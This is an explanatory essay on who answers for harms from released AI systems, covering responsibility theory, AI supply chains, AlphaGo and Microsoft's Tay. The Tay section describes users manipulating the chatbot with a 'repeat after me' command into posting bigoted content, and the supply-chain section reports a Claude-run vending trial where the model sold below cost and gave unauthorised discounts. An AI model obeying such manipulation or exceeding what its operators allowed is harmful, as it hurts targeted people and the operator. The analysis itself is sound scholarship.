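# Who answers when a released AI system behaves unexpectedly

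## What responsibility means, and who stands behind a released AI system

Released artificial intelligence (AI) systems sometimes behave in ways that their builders and operators neither chose nor foresaw. For example, a chatbot might make an offer that its owner never authorised, or a program that writes and runs code might delete files that nobody wanted deleted. When such behaviour harms someone, who should answer for it is partly a moral question, partly a legal one, and partly a matter of finding out what happened.

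The question is older than present-day AI. In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum wrote about how societies lose accountability when they hand important tasks to computers. In 2004 Andreas Matthias, writing about machines that learn, called the hardest version of this problem the "responsibility gap". It occurs when it seems fair to hold someone responsible for a harm, but nobody had enough control or knowledge to be fairly held responsible.

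### Senses of responsibility

The word "responsible" has several senses, and someone can be responsible in one sense but not another. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart listed four in 1968. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) complain in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* that debates about AI rarely reflect this variety.

Suppose a driver with no history of illness faints at the wheel and injures a cyclist. The driver caused the injury, but few people would blame the driver, who neither chose to faint nor had reason to expect it. The law in some places may still require the driver or the driver's insurer to pay. The cyclist can also reasonably want an explanation, whoever pays.

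Causing a harm is the least demanding of these relations. *Mind the Gap* (Goetze, 2022) treats it as necessary but not sufficient for blame. To be blameworthy, a person must also be someone whom others may appropriately resent, reprimand or punish for what happened. Besides retribution, Goetze says, blame serves to show wrongdoers the moral reasons they ignored and push them to do better. Software is not sensitive to moral reasons, so on this view blaming it achieves nothing beyond some emotional relief.

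Liability is a legal duty to compensate for harm. It often depends on fault, but under strict liability the victim does not have to prove fault. Accountability means having to explain to those affected or to the public what happened, and to face consequences. The political scientist Mark Bovens describes it as a relation between an actor, who must explain and justify their conduct, and a forum, which can ask questions and pass judgement. The forum may be a court, a regulator or, in some circumstances, a journalist.

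Cooper, Laufer, Nissenbaum and colleagues (2022), in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, distinguish accountable parties, who step forward to answer, from liable parties, who step forward to compensate. A company can therefore pay a victim without explaining what happened, or publish a frank account of its mistakes without paying anyone. The paper also says that the accountable actor need not be the person who did wrong. An institution may pick someone because that person can explain the system, holds a senior post or has the money.

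### Control, knowledge and the idea of a mere tool

Most accounts of blame rest on two conditions that go back to Aristotle. Coeckelbergh (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence, Responsibility Attribution, and a Relational Justification of Explainability*, describes them as a control condition (the person originates the action and has enough control over it) and a knowledge condition (the person is aware of what they are doing).

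Philosophers disagree about what counts as control. Some require that the person intended the outcome. John Fischer and Mark Ravizza require that the behaviour came from the person's own psychological mechanisms, and that those mechanisms respond to moral reasons. For AI, the knowledge condition probably matters more, because it leaves people open to blame even if they did not know that harm could follow, provided they *should* have known.

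Goetze describes two views of when ignorance is blameworthy. Michael Zimmerman holds that it is blameworthy only if it results from an earlier act the person knew was wrong, such as skipping a safety test they knew they should run. George Sher holds that people can be responsible even if they were never aware of acting wrongly, as long as their ignorance came from the beliefs, desires and dispositions that make them who they are. A developer who sincerely never thought to test for some failure is blameless on Zimmerman's view but may be responsible on Sher's.

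What people should have known also changes with experience. *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, recalls a programmer who released an experimental "worm", code that copies itself, and lost control of it when it spread much faster than he had expected. Worms were so new then that one could seriously ask whether he had been negligent. Nobody would accept surprise as an excuse now. By the same reasoning, an AI failure that a developer could not fairly have been expected to foresee in 2016 may be inexcusable in 2026.

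Both conditions are easy to meet with ordinary tools, which largely explains the appeal of the instrumental view, that technology is only a tool and some human is therefore always responsible for what it does. A corkscrew does nothing until a person turns it, and that person knows what will happen next. If it snaps, either the manufacturer made it badly or the owner misused it.

Gunkel (2017), in *Mind the gap*, describes the instrumental view as a standard presumption of computer ethics, and a useful one because it rules out the excuse that "the computer did it". His objection is that some machines replace the tool's user, as a self-driving car replaces the driver. In February 2016 the US road-safety regulator told Google that, for the vehicle design Google had described, it would interpret "driver" to mean the self-driving system and none of the occupants. Gunkel does not reject the instrumental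 view entirely, since lawnmowers and telephones remain tools.

Coeckelbergh assumes throughout that only humans can be responsible, but points out that this still leaves open whether humans can always take responsibility for what an AI system does, and which humans are responsible.

### Four barriers and four gaps

In her 1996 essay on the second of these difficulties, Nissenbaum described four barriers that keep people from answering for harm even when it results from human choices. Cooper and colleagues have updated all four for machine learning.

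The problem of many hands is the difficulty of finding a responsible person when many people each contributed a small part to an outcome. In software it arises at several levels. No single employee makes all the decisions in a company. Separate teams write different modules and use others from outside the company. The finished program depends on other programs and on hardware, which can also fail.

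The standard example of shared responsibility is the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine that used no AI. In the 1980s it gave six patients massive overdoses and contributed to the deaths of three. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner analysed the accidents and found software errors, inadequate testing, a bad interface, overconfidence and poor follow-up of accident reports. They found it hard to blame any one person. Machine learning makes blame even harder to place, because developers build on ready-trained models that many people have already worked on. Cooper and colleagues nonetheless regard tracing such harms as a technical problem that people can solve, not a limit on what anyone could know.

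"Bugs" are Nissenbaum's second barrier to accountability. If everyone accepts errors as a natural hazard of programming, nobody has to answer for a particular one. Statistical systems make this excuse more plausible. When a skin-cancer detector with 94% accuracy misses a tumour, its makers can say they expected some misses.

People also use the computer as a scapegoat. They blame it because it is closest to the harm, though Nissenbaum compares this to blaming the bullet in a shooting. Cooper and colleagues note that a developer can switch between the two excuses, calling an error a bug when pressed about the error rate and citing the error rate when pressed about the bug. They also describe the reverse of blaming the computer, where a manufacturer blames the human user. Madeleine Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system they had little control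 over.

The last barrier is ownership without liability. Software companies claim strong property rights in their products but disclaim responsibility for them in click-through terms of service. Some also cite trade secrets to keep out independent auditors, which makes the other barriers harder to remove.

These barriers are causes. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci classify the results, and argue that the "responsibility gap" is really at least four gaps:

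- A culpability gap: something goes wrong and nobody fairly deserves the blame. An automated car crashes in a way that no individual could have predicted or prevented.
- A moral accountability gap: people cannot explain their own actions to one another. A doctor who relies on a diagnostic program cannot tell the patient the reasons for the diagnosis.
- A public accountability gap: public bodies cannot explain their decisions to citizens. A welfare agency uses a private contractor's software, and the contractor cannot or will not disclose why it failed.
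- An active responsibility gap: people who make or use AI do not see, or do not act on, their duty to prevent harm. A manager looks only at the technical benefits of a product.

An active responsibility gap opens before any harm occurs, while the others appear afterwards, when someone asks questions. The gaps also need different remedies. A tool that makes a diagnostic program's reasoning easier to understand would help the doctor but wouldn't solve the problem with the manager.

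Scholars disagree about how much culpability gaps matter. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025) denies that autonomous AI causes a responsibility gap. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller accept that it causes some, but compare them to a bridge collapse for which nobody is culpable, which society tolerates if the builders took all reasonable precautions. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that some such gaps are tolerable, but say the comparison comes close to begging the question. Engineers know what reasonable care means for a bridge, while lawyers are still arguing about what it means for AI. They also warn that the more easily people can escape blame with a legitimate excuse, the less reason they have to be careful.

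### The chain behind a present-day system

An AI product now usually comes from several organisations. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) started from 36 large model providers and used more than 13,000 public documents to map a network of about 9,700 organisations that supply one another with chips, computing power, data, models and money. The map is incomplete because public documents omit private deals. Most of these organisations will never matter to a particular complaint. The following parties tend to matter, though how much each one sees depends on contracts and settings.

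| Party | What it can usually see | What it can usually change |
|---|---|---|
| Data sources: people and firms whose text, images or labels go into training | Their own material, but seldom which models learn from it | What they publish or supply |
| Model developer: trains the underlying model | Training data and test results; some of the use, if it runs the model itself | The model's general behaviour, its usage rules, which versions it offers |
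| Application maker: builds a product on the model | The product's instructions, connected documents and tools, and its logs | All of these, plus default settings, permissions and the choice of model |
| Operator: configures the system and sets it running for a purpose | Its own aims and policies, and whatever records the product displays | Settings, the documents it supplies, human checks, whether the system runs at all |
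| User: types the request or receives the result | The conversation on the screen | The request, and whether to rely on the answer |
| Hosting platform: rents out the servers or publishes the output | Account details, traffic, public posts | Whether the account, post or service stays up |

One company may fill several of these roles, as OpenAI does by both developing models and running its own chatbot. But a developer that publishes its model for anyone to download may not know how people use it, and cannot recall the copies.

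Information about risks often does not pass between the firms in the chain. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives several reasons: firms keep what they know about risks to themselves, most likely for commercial confidentiality; a firm may not realise that it has created a risk; and some risks arise only when one firm's component is combined with another's. The European Union's AI Act divides duties among model providers, system providers and operators (which it calls "deployers"). Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, argue that AI agents, which act with little step-by-step human direction, widen the differences in what these parties know.

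Better communication would not remove every surprise, however. Gardhouse and colleagues describe a 2025 trial in which the AI company Anthropic had its model, Claude, run a vending machine in the company's office. Claude sold metal cubes below cost and gave employees steep discounts when they asked. Anthropic had not foreseen the discounts, even though it had developed the model and could watch the shop on its own premises. In a later trial at the *Wall Street Journal*, an improved version lost more than $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation 5.

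### A refund that the shop never offered

In a hypothetical case, a shop sells coffee machines online and takes back unopened goods within 30 days. A customer asks the shop's chatbot about returns, and it offers a full refund within 90 days, even on opened goods. She buys a machine for £300, opens it and dislikes it. On day 60 she asks for a refund, and the shop refuses.

The shop had uploaded its returns policy as a scanned image, which the chatbot product could not read. When the product found no matching document, by default it let the underlying model answer from its general training. That training had included thousands of other shops' policies, and the model generated a typical one.

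The shop, as operator, knew its own policy and could have asked the chatbot about refunds before launch. It did not know that the scan was unreadable, because the upload page had displayed a green tick. The application maker had chosen the default setting because shops dislike a chatbot that keeps declining to answer. It could have changed the setting in an afternoon, but it did not know this shop's terms. The model developer knew that its models sometimes produce fluent but false answers, and its documentation warned of this, but it could not see the scan or the setting. The cloud company that hosted the chatbot kept the servers running and had no reason to read the conversation. The shops whose policies went into the training data did not know any of this was happening. The customer controlled only her question and her decision to trust the reply.

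The shop points to the green tick, the application maker to the scan and the model, and the developer to its documentation and the application maker's default. Any of them can also point to the small print under the chat window warning that answers may contain mistakes. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) calls this a "nobody's fault" environment, in which upstream and downstream firms plausibly blame each other and too few records exist to settle the matter. Sometimes each firm has followed its own rules. *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (2026) describes AI hiring systems in which every party can claim compliance while the combined system discriminates.

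Still, the refund case is probably not a true responsibility gap. The shop and the application maker each skipped an easy check that would have caught the error, and both should have known better, so they share a small amount of blame. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* proposes dividing responsibility according to each party's contribution, knowledge, control and capacity to prevent the harm. By that test, most of the responsibility falls on the shop and the application maker, and little on the developer.

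In a different version of the case, the policy is readable, the default is cautious, the chatbot has passed hundreds of test questions, and it makes the false offer once in 100,000 conversations. It is hard to name anyone who did wrong, but the customer is still £300 short. Strict liability suits this kind of case. Cooper and colleagues favour placing it on whoever is best positioned to prevent the harm, so that the victim does not bear the cost of bad luck.

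There are therefore three separate questions: whether anyone is to blame, whether that person can be found, and whether they can be made to answer. Blame depends on control and knowledge. Finding the person depends on traceability, the ability to follow a system's action back through records to the people who caused or permitted it. Coeckelbergh notes that without such records, attribution fails however clear the principles are. Making the person answer depends on courts, regulators, contracts and money.

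The customer can easily find the shop because its name is on her receipt, but she is unlikely to find the engineer who chose the default setting. Whether she can make the shop answer depends on whether a court will treat the chatbot's offer as the shop's own and whether the small print protects the shop. Neither question requires deciding how much blame the shop deserves. If an anonymous operator had carelessly set a system running instead, the operator would clearly be to blame, but she would have nobody to send the claim to.

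## AlphaGo, 2016: designers who could not predict their program's moves

In March 2016, a computer program called AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, a South Korean professional with 18 world titles, at the board game Go by four games to one. Everyone knew that DeepMind, an AI company owned by Google, had built the program, and nobody was hurt, so nobody needed compensation. The match therefore isolates the question of whether people can deserve blame, or in this case credit, for something their program did if they could not have predicted it.

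### How AlphaGo chose a move

Two Go players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, each trying to surround more territory than the other. A player has about 250 legal moves on each turn and a game lasts about 150 moves, so no computer can work through every continuation. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang et al., 2016) explains how AlphaGo reduced the number of continuations it had to search. The paper describes the version that beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0 in October 2015. Lee Sedol faced an improved version five months later.

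The team first trained a neural network, a large set of adjustable numbers that turns an input into an output, to imitate expert players. The training data was 30 million positions from games on an online Go server. Given a position, the network produced a probability for each legal move, and training adjusted its numbers to make the experts' moves more probable. On positions held back from training, it picked the expert's move 57% of the time, compared with about 44% for the best result from other research groups.

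The designers then trained a copy of the network through self-play. It played against earlier versions of itself, scoring +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and the training procedure made moves from won games more likely and moves from lost games less likely. The designers did not specify why any move was good. After training, the copy beat the original in more than 80% of their games.

The team then used self-play games to train a separate "value network", which estimates who will win from a single position. They drew 30 million positions, each from a different game, because a network trained on whole games had memorised the results instead of learning to judge positions.

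During a match, AlphaGo combined these parts in a tree search, which explores possible continuations branch by branch. At each step of a simulated game, the search followed the move with the highest total of two numbers. One was the average result of earlier simulations that went through that move. The other was a bonus proportional to P/(1 + N), where P is the probability the imitation network gave the move and N is the number of times the search had tried it. AlphaGo scored each new position it reached with the value network and by quickly playing the game out to the end. It then combined the two scores and used the result to update the average for every move along the path. When the search ended, AlphaGo played the move it had tried most often.

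The bonus steers the search towards moves that humans like, but only at first. If the imitation network gives a familiar move a probability of 30% and an odd one 0.01%, the familiar move starts with a bonus 3,000 times larger. After the search has tried the familiar move 2,999 times, its bonus has shrunk to that of the untried odd move (0.3/3,000 = 0.0001). If the odd move then scores better in simulations, the search keeps returning to it and AlphaGo may play it.

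The designers understood every step of this procedure but still couldn't say which move it would produce. The networks stored what they had learned in a mass of numbers, not as a list of rules that a person could read. The choice of move also depended on the opponent's play and on more simulations than anyone could follow by hand, each with some randomness in it. In practice, the only way to find out what AlphaGo would play was to run it. This was partly a consequence of the goal, since designers who could name AlphaGo's moves in advance could have beaten Lee themselves. Gunkel quotes Thore Graepel, one of AlphaGo's creators, as saying that "the moves it then comes up with are out of our hands".

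### Move 37 and move 78

Aja Huang, one of AlphaGo's lead programmers, sat opposite Lee throughout the match. He read each of AlphaGo's moves from a monitor and placed the stone on the board, as RealKM's *How Google's AlphaGo beat a Go world champion* describes. Huang deserves credit for helping to design the search, but nobody would praise or blame him for a particular move just because he placed the stone.

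In game two, AlphaGo played move 37 on the fifth line from the edge. Professionals generally avoided such moves so early in a game because they tend to give the opponent secure territory along the side. AlphaGo won the game. Google put the chance of a human playing the move at 1 in 10,000. This figure presumably came from the network trained on expert games, the part of the program that estimates what a human would do. If so, the search had found that the move led to good results even though the network had given it a very low probability.

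Lee won game four. Google gave his move 78 the same odds, 1 in 10,000, and AlphaGo answered it badly. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, wrote on Twitter that the mistake came at move 79. At that point the value network still estimated AlphaGo's chance of winning at about 70%. The estimate fell sharply only around move 87, so AlphaGo chose the moves in between using a badly mistaken estimate of the position. AlphaGo's designers had predicted neither this blunder nor the most admired move of the match, which the same procedure had produced.

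### Matthias's argument

Twelve years earlier, Matthias, in *The responsibility gap*, had argued that machines like this would leave some harms with nobody to answer for them. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. It is just to hold someone responsible for an outcome only if they had enough control over it. They must have known the relevant facts and been free to choose among alternatives.
2. With an ordinary machine, someone has that control. The manufacturer specifies what the machine will do, and the operating manual passes control to the operator. The operator answers for what happens when the machine works as specified, and the manufacturer answers when it does not.
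3. A machine that learns can change its own rules as it runs. Neither the manufacturer nor the operator can then predict or control what it will do in a particular situation.
4. Often nobody can supervise the machine either, because it works too fast or has information that a human supervisor lacks.
5. Therefore, for some of the things such machines do, it is not just to hold anyone responsible.

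Matthias illustrates the second premise with a candle. If you use one properly and burn your house down, you are responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because people don't expect candles to explode.

Matthias's example for the third premise is a lift in an office tower that learns from the traffic in the building. It strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the missed meeting costs a great deal of money. The manufacturer may be able to prove that waiting times will approach the best possible in the long run. But the lift learns by trial and error, so some errors are a normal part of its operation and not a defect. He also does not think society will give up such machines, since simpler programs cannot handle jobs like traffic control or medical diagnosis.

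*The Accountability Horizon* (2026) counts Matthias among the "fatalists", who think that nothing can resolve the gap. That seems a little strong, since he says that *traditional* concepts of responsibility cannot bridge it and ends by calling for a way to address it in moral practice and legislation.

Matthias's argument establishes at most a gap in blame, not in legal liability. He mostly treats moral responsibility and legal liability together, but only blame plausibly requires control. Under strict liability, the lift's manufacturer might have to pay for the missed meeting even if it could not have prevented it.

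### Testing the argument on AlphaGo

AlphaGo shows that designers may be unable to predict what their program will do, though not quite for Matthias's reason. He puts most weight on machines that keep learning while in use. Silver and colleagues describe a system whose networks were fully trained before the search used them, so DeepMind could test the program much as it would play. In those tests, AlphaGo won 494 of 495 games against other Go programs. Go experts also found errors in its games against Fan Hui, according to Wikipedia's *AlphaGo versus Lee Sedol*. Before the Lee match, DeepMind therefore knew that AlphaGo was very strong and had reason to expect some mistakes, though it couldn't have said what they would be.

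The unpredictability also had narrow limits. AlphaGo could only produce legal Go moves, so it could not insult Lee or spend Google's money. At worst, it would lose the match and embarrass the company. Its designers had trained it to win and hoped it would find strong moves that humans overlook, and move 37 fits that description.

How predictable AlphaGo was therefore depends on how its play is described. Nobody could predict that it would place a stone on the fifth line at move 37, but its designers could predict strong and sometimes strange play, with occasional blunders. Which of these descriptions matters for responsibility?

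Matthias dismisses a similar idea in a footnote. He says that even if 97% of lifts perform within 1% of their best, this does not rule out errors, so it does not help settle who is responsible. But people are often blamed based on this kind of knowledge. A driver who speeds past a school does not know which child, if any, will run into the road. The driver is still to blame for an accident because they knew what kind of harm could happen and that speeding made it more likely.

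If knowing the kind of harm is enough for responsibility, Matthias's conclusion does not follow for systems as confined as AlphaGo. It may not follow for one of his own examples, a robot dog that learns to gallop to save battery power and then knocks over a small child. The manufacturer may never have thought of galloping, but anyone who sells a moving toy for use around small children should think about collisions.

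His argument is stronger when a system can do many different things. An AI agent that can run any code or publish any text could cause a kind of harm that nobody had considered.

### Blaming the decision to release

DeepMind controlled whether AlphaGo played at all, even though it didn't control move 37. Many critics of the responsibility gap start by arguing that releasing an unpredictable system is a choice for which people can deserve blame. The philosopher Peter Königs holds that if carelessness, recklessness or malice led an autonomous system to cause harm, whoever behaved that way is plainly to blame. Porter, in a thesis on unforeseen harms from autonomous systems, likewise traces responsibility to human "principals", the people on whose behalf the system acts, and to their decisions. Even Matthias grants that a manufacturer might be responsible for *selling* lifts that learn if the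 manual didn't make the dangers clear.

Matthias adds, however, that there may have been no safer product to sell. His best example is a program that looks for lung cancer in places with no experienced pathologist. Its programmers made it very unlikely to miss a cancer, but this means it raises more false alarms. A healthy patient who receives a cancer diagnosis suffers badly, but the programmers chose the less dangerous kind of error, and the machine's limits were known in advance. In such a case, he says, society has decided to use a risky technology because it expects the benefits to outweigh the risks.

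Königs wants engineers to do more to foresee and limit harm, but Champagne (2025), in *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"*, gives the more radical reply that nobody can do this for a truly autonomous machine. If such a machine spontaneously murdered people, Champagne argues, it would make no difference whether Disney or the Taliban had built it. Champagne also rejects a comparison with a soldier who shoots an arrow after taking every reasonable precaution and kills someone anyway, because that would mean treating the harm as a malfunction, whereas an AI system can "unexpectedly *function*". Move 37 was a harmless example, since AlphaGo was not malfunctioning when it played the move.

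But Champagne's answer applies only to autonomy in a strict sense, resembling free will, and Champagne says that nobody has yet built robots that make their own decisions. AlphaGo doesn't qualify, because its designers made the networks and search procedure that produced each of its moves. Champagne also argues that companies should either not release such machines or publicly accept the consequences beforehand, which is close to what Königs's side wants.

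Matthias's answer is harder to dismiss. People deserve blame for releasing a system only if they were wrong to release it. If the cancer program saves many lives, and its makers tested it properly and published its error rate, they were probably right to release it. The patient with the false diagnosis has still been harmed, but nobody deserves blame for that harm.

Gunkel adds the practical objection that developers who had to answer for every unintended result of a learning system might become reluctant to release one. He concedes that this could be good, as safety testing is for medicines. The objection concerns the effects of blaming developers, who might deserve the blame even if those effects were bad.

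Königs accepts that some such gaps exist but thinks they need not cause much concern. Champagne calls that position incoherent because a "responsibility gap", like a calamity, is bad by definition, so nobody can admit that one exists and remain indifferent. This argument depends heavily on the choice of a word. Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, even argues that some gaps are welcome. A doctor who can save only one of two patients will fail someone whatever she decides, and letting a machine choose could spare her part of that burden. If Danaher is right about any of these cases, showing that a gap exists is not enough to show that society should close it.

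### Denying that there is a gap

In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, Daniel Tigard denies that there is a gap and argues that moral responsibility is a flexible process that can take in new technologies. Danaher summarises the core of his case as two possibilities. If responsibility for what the machine did traces back to a human, that human is responsible and there is no gap. If it traces back to nobody, and the machine is not a fit target for blame either, there is still no gap, because it would be a mistake to demand that somebody take the blame, just as it would be after lightning burns down a barn.

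Danaher notes that Tigard also makes the more contentious suggestion that people might properly hold certain machines responsible, in some senses of the word. *Artificial Moral Responsibility* (Tigard, 2021) examines how people can and cannot do this.

A defender of the responsibility gap can reply that Tigard's second possibility, in which it seems fair to hold someone responsible but nobody qualifies, is itself the gap. Tigard says that the apparent fairness is misleading in such cases. But lightning is a poor comparison, because nobody designs and sells it. Champagne contrasts robots with hurricanes in the same way, arguing that because humans make robots, it is reasonable to expect a human to answer for the injuries robots cause. Champagne also observes that people do not change their moral habits without a real reason. If the practice of holding people responsible has to be extended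 to cover learning machines, the older practice presumably left something out.

Both sides can accept that some harms leave no human who deserves blame. They disagree about whether a victim who still wants someone to answer is making a mistake. Often the victim isn't, because an answer can be an explanation or a payment, and people can provide either without being at fault. Gunkel points out that AlphaGo could not explain its own moves, so its programmers and the commentators had to explain them, even though none of them had chosen the moves.

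### Who beat Lee Sedol?

Most of this literature is about blame, but Gunkel asks who deserves credit for beating Lee. On the instrumental view, the programmers won, using AlphaGo as their tool. But they had deliberately built a program whose play exceeded their own knowledge. Most press reports credited AlphaGo with the victory, and a published ranking listed it as the second-best player in the world. Gunkel thinks the instrumental view no longer gives an obvious answer, though he does not conclude that the program is a moral agent. He makes the same point about blame using Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that posted bigoted messages.

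Google's own account called AlphaGo "really a human achievement". This is compatible with Graepel's remark that the moves were out of the designers' hands, because Google was crediting them with the victory, not with each move. DeepMind's staff set out to build a program that would win and succeeded through skill, so they deserve credit for the win. None of them set out to play move 37, so they deserve credit for it only indirectly, much as a teacher does for a pupil's good idea.

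Vallor and Vierkant (2024) would warn against making too much of the designers' lack of control. In *Find the Gap*, they call the control and knowledge conditions a "red herring" in debates about AI, because cognitive science shows that individual humans have very similar difficulty knowing and controlling what they do. Strong Go players, for example, often cannot fully explain why a move looks right to them, but nobody denied Lee credit for move 78 on those grounds.

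Danaher reports that Sven Nyholm distinguishes positive responsibility, which concerns praise and reward, from negative responsibility, which concerns blame and punishment, and thinks that machines can create gaps in both. It seems unfair for a company to take credit for its system's successes because it built the system, but disown the failures because the system is unpredictable.

Credit and blame have different conditions, however, because DeepMind earned credit by setting out to win and doing so through skill, whereas people can deserve blame for harm they never intended if they were careless. Both depend on how people acted as well as on the result, so a team whose program won by luck would deserve little credit, and a team that took every reasonable precaution may deserve no blame for a bad outcome.

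In practice, the more obvious difference is that people avoid blame and compete for credit. The AlphaGo paper has 20 authors and lists which of them designed the search, trained the networks or managed the project. RealKM puts the team behind the program at more than 100 scientists. The acknowledgements thank Fan Hui, the referee and several colleagues, but not the people whose online games supplied the 30 million training positions. Google gave the $1 million prize to UNICEF and to organisations that support Go and science education, without having to decide who deserved credit for the win.

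Contributors can also go uncredited when the result is a mathematical proof. Suppose an AI company publishes a computer-checked proof that its system produced. Outside mathematicians accept the proof but notice that it rests on earlier human work the company never cited.

The computer check could not have caught this, because it tests whether each step of a proof follows, not whose idea the step was. The unpredictability of AI does not excuse the omission either. Even if nobody at the company could have predicted the proof, people can compare a finished proof with the literature before they publish it. They can also add missing citations afterwards, which makes this kind of failure much easier to correct than a false diagnosis of cancer.

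## Tay, 2016, and Grok, 2025: who answers for a chatbot's abuse

Microsoft released a chatbot called Tay on 23 March 2016, eight days after AlphaGo's last game against Lee Sedol. Tay could publish almost any sentence on Twitter, while AlphaGo could only place stones on a board. Thousands of strangers could also try to influence what Tay wrote. Within a day, Tay had praised Hitler, insulted a woman by name and called for genocide. In July 2025, Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, also praised Hitler on the same platform, by then called X.

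The companies behind Tay and Grok were easy to identify. It was less clear whether anyone at those companies deserved blame, and how much of an explanation the public could get from them.

### Sixteen hours online

Tay imitated the way Americans aged 18 to 24 write online. Microsoft advertised that the bot would get smarter the more people chatted with it. Tay's first post went out at 8:14 am, according to Know Your Meme's *Tay AI*. Journalists who tried the bot in its first hours found it funny, rude and sometimes confusing.

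At about 2 pm Eastern time, someone told the users of /pol/, a board on the anonymous forum 4chan, about Tay. They began steering it towards Hitler and other favourite subjects of the board, and shared screenshots of the results. It apparently took them nearly six more hours to find their most effective method, which was to write "repeat after me" followed by whatever they wanted Tay to say. Within minutes, one of them had posted instructions for the others.

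Microsoft's staff seem to have intervened before the company took Tay offline. The Washington Post's *Trolls turned Tay, Microsoft's fun millennial AI bot, into a genocidal maniac* (2016) reports that Tay at first agreed with a user who supported Gamergate, a harassment campaign against women in the video game industry, but later sent a few nearly identical replies condemning it.

Just after midnight Tay posted that it needed sleep, and Microsoft took it offline. It had been running for about 16 hours and had sent more than 93,000 posts by the count in Neff and Nagy's *Talking to Bots* (2016), or nearly 100 a minute.

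Accounts differ on when Microsoft began deleting the worst posts. Know Your Meme reports that Microsoft deleted them throughout the first day, while a Verge report reprinted by Zeus News (2016) says the clean-up started the next morning. The timing could help show whether Microsoft was monitoring its bot or learned of the posts from the public.

Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft's research division, apologised on 25 March. Five days later Microsoft switched the account back on by mistake. It sent 4,200 posts in 15 minutes, many of them telling users "You are too fast, please take a rest", before the company shut it down again.

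### Posts on command and posts of its own

Many of Tay's worst posts repeated users' words. BuzzFeed News' *How The Internet Turned Microsoft's AI Chatbot Into A Neo-Nazi* shows a user trying to get Tay to make an antisemitic remark. Tay replied that it was not one to comment on such issues, but when the user told it to repeat the remark, it did. Another user had it repeat a white supremacist slogan.

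Blame is easy to place when Tay repeated what users told it to say. The users chose the words and knew what Tay would post, so they meet both the control and the knowledge conditions. Microsoft did not choose the words, but it had in effect let anyone post under its name. The repeating involved no learning, so nobody needed to predict how a neural network would develop. An employee could have found the problem by typing "repeat after me" and something offensive.

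The reason for the function is less certain. BuzzFeed News describes it as one of Tay's games, which suggests that someone included it deliberately. flyingpenguin's blog post *Repeat After Me* argues that it was a hand-written rule left over from ALICE, an old open-source chatbot library, and that Microsoft's quality checks should have removed it. The blog post's explanation is an inference from Tay's behaviour by people outside the company. On either account, the fault lies in something a person wrote or failed to delete.

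Tay's photo game caused similar trouble. Tay could circle a face in a picture and add a caption, and users sent it pictures of Hitler. Smerity points out in *TayAndYou* that the game used only a few captions, so users could keep trying pictures until one got a caption that fitted badly.

Tay made other offensive posts without any such command. When someone asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, Tay answered that "ricky gervais learned totalitarianism from adolf hitler, the inventor of atheism". It called feminism a "cult" but also posted "i love feminism now". These posts look more like the output of a program joining words that often appear near each other than the views of a bot that trolls had converted.

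There are at least three explanations for the posts that Tay composed, and they point to different people:

- Tay learned from its users after launch. Ethics Unwrapped's *A.I. & Trust*, a university case study, reports that a user told Tay that Jews "prolly" carried out the attacks of 11 September 2001, and that Tay soon posted the same claim without the "prolly". If so, users supplied the content and Microsoft chose to let strangers teach its bot in public.
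- Tay copied its training data. Smerity found that one apparently witty reply duplicated a month-old tweet, and argues that many of the most notorious posts were near copies too. Microsoft had selected that data, and had described it as "modeled, cleaned, and filtered".
- Tay combined harmless fragments into something offensive. In that case nobody wrote the sentence or could have predicted it.

Smerity goes further and suggests that Tay may not have learned anything after launch. A handful of matching tweets cannot establish that, but Microsoft never published enough about the system to refute it. This matters because Gunkel treats Tay as an example of Matthias's responsibility gap, arguing that it learned its bigotry from users and that its programmers could not have foreseen this. That description is wrong for the repeated posts. Only the posts in the third group come close to a gap, and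 even there the kind of harm was predictable, since anyone who trains a program on social media and lets it write freely should expect some vile output.

### Microsoft's two statements

Microsoft first responded in an email to news organisations. A spokesperson called Tay "as much a social and cultural experiment, as it is technical" and said the company had become aware of "a coordinated effort by some users" to make it respond inappropriately. The email did not mention any mistake by Microsoft.

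Two days after the launch, Lee apologized in Microsoft's *Learning from Tay's introduction*. He still described a "coordinated attack", but added that the company had made a "critical oversight" in its preparations. "We take full responsibility for not seeing this possibility ahead of time", he wrote. BBC's *Tay* noted at the time that he did not say what the vulnerability was.

Gunkel finds both Microsoft's email and its apology inadequate. He says the email sought to "blame the victim", meaning the public that had talked to Tay. On his reading, the apology accepted responsibility only for failing to anticipate the posts and attributed the posts themselves to Tay, since Tay is the subject of Lee's sentence about the "wildly inappropriate and reprehensible words and images". Gunkel compares Microsoft to a parent who apologises for a teenage daughter and puts her in time out.

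This reading is too hard on Lee in one respect. He did apologise for the posts, opening by saying that Microsoft was "deeply sorry for the unintended offensive and hurtful tweets". Writing that a program posted something doesn't shift blame onto the program, just as a zookeeper who leaves a gate open and writes that "the tiger then bit a visitor" isn't blaming the tiger. People who admit to carelessness normally answer for its foreseeable results too, and Lee wrote that Tay posted what it did "as a result" of the oversight.

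Bryson (2016), in *Bot authoring is not tool building*, is kinder to Microsoft. She holds that people are responsible for the robots they make, and thinks the company should have known better but "took ownership of their mistake". She contrasts this with Tony Veale, a maker of Twitter bots who, by her account, told a conference that anyone who held him responsible for his bots did not understand agency. Compared with Veale, Lee clearly accepted human responsibility in his apology.

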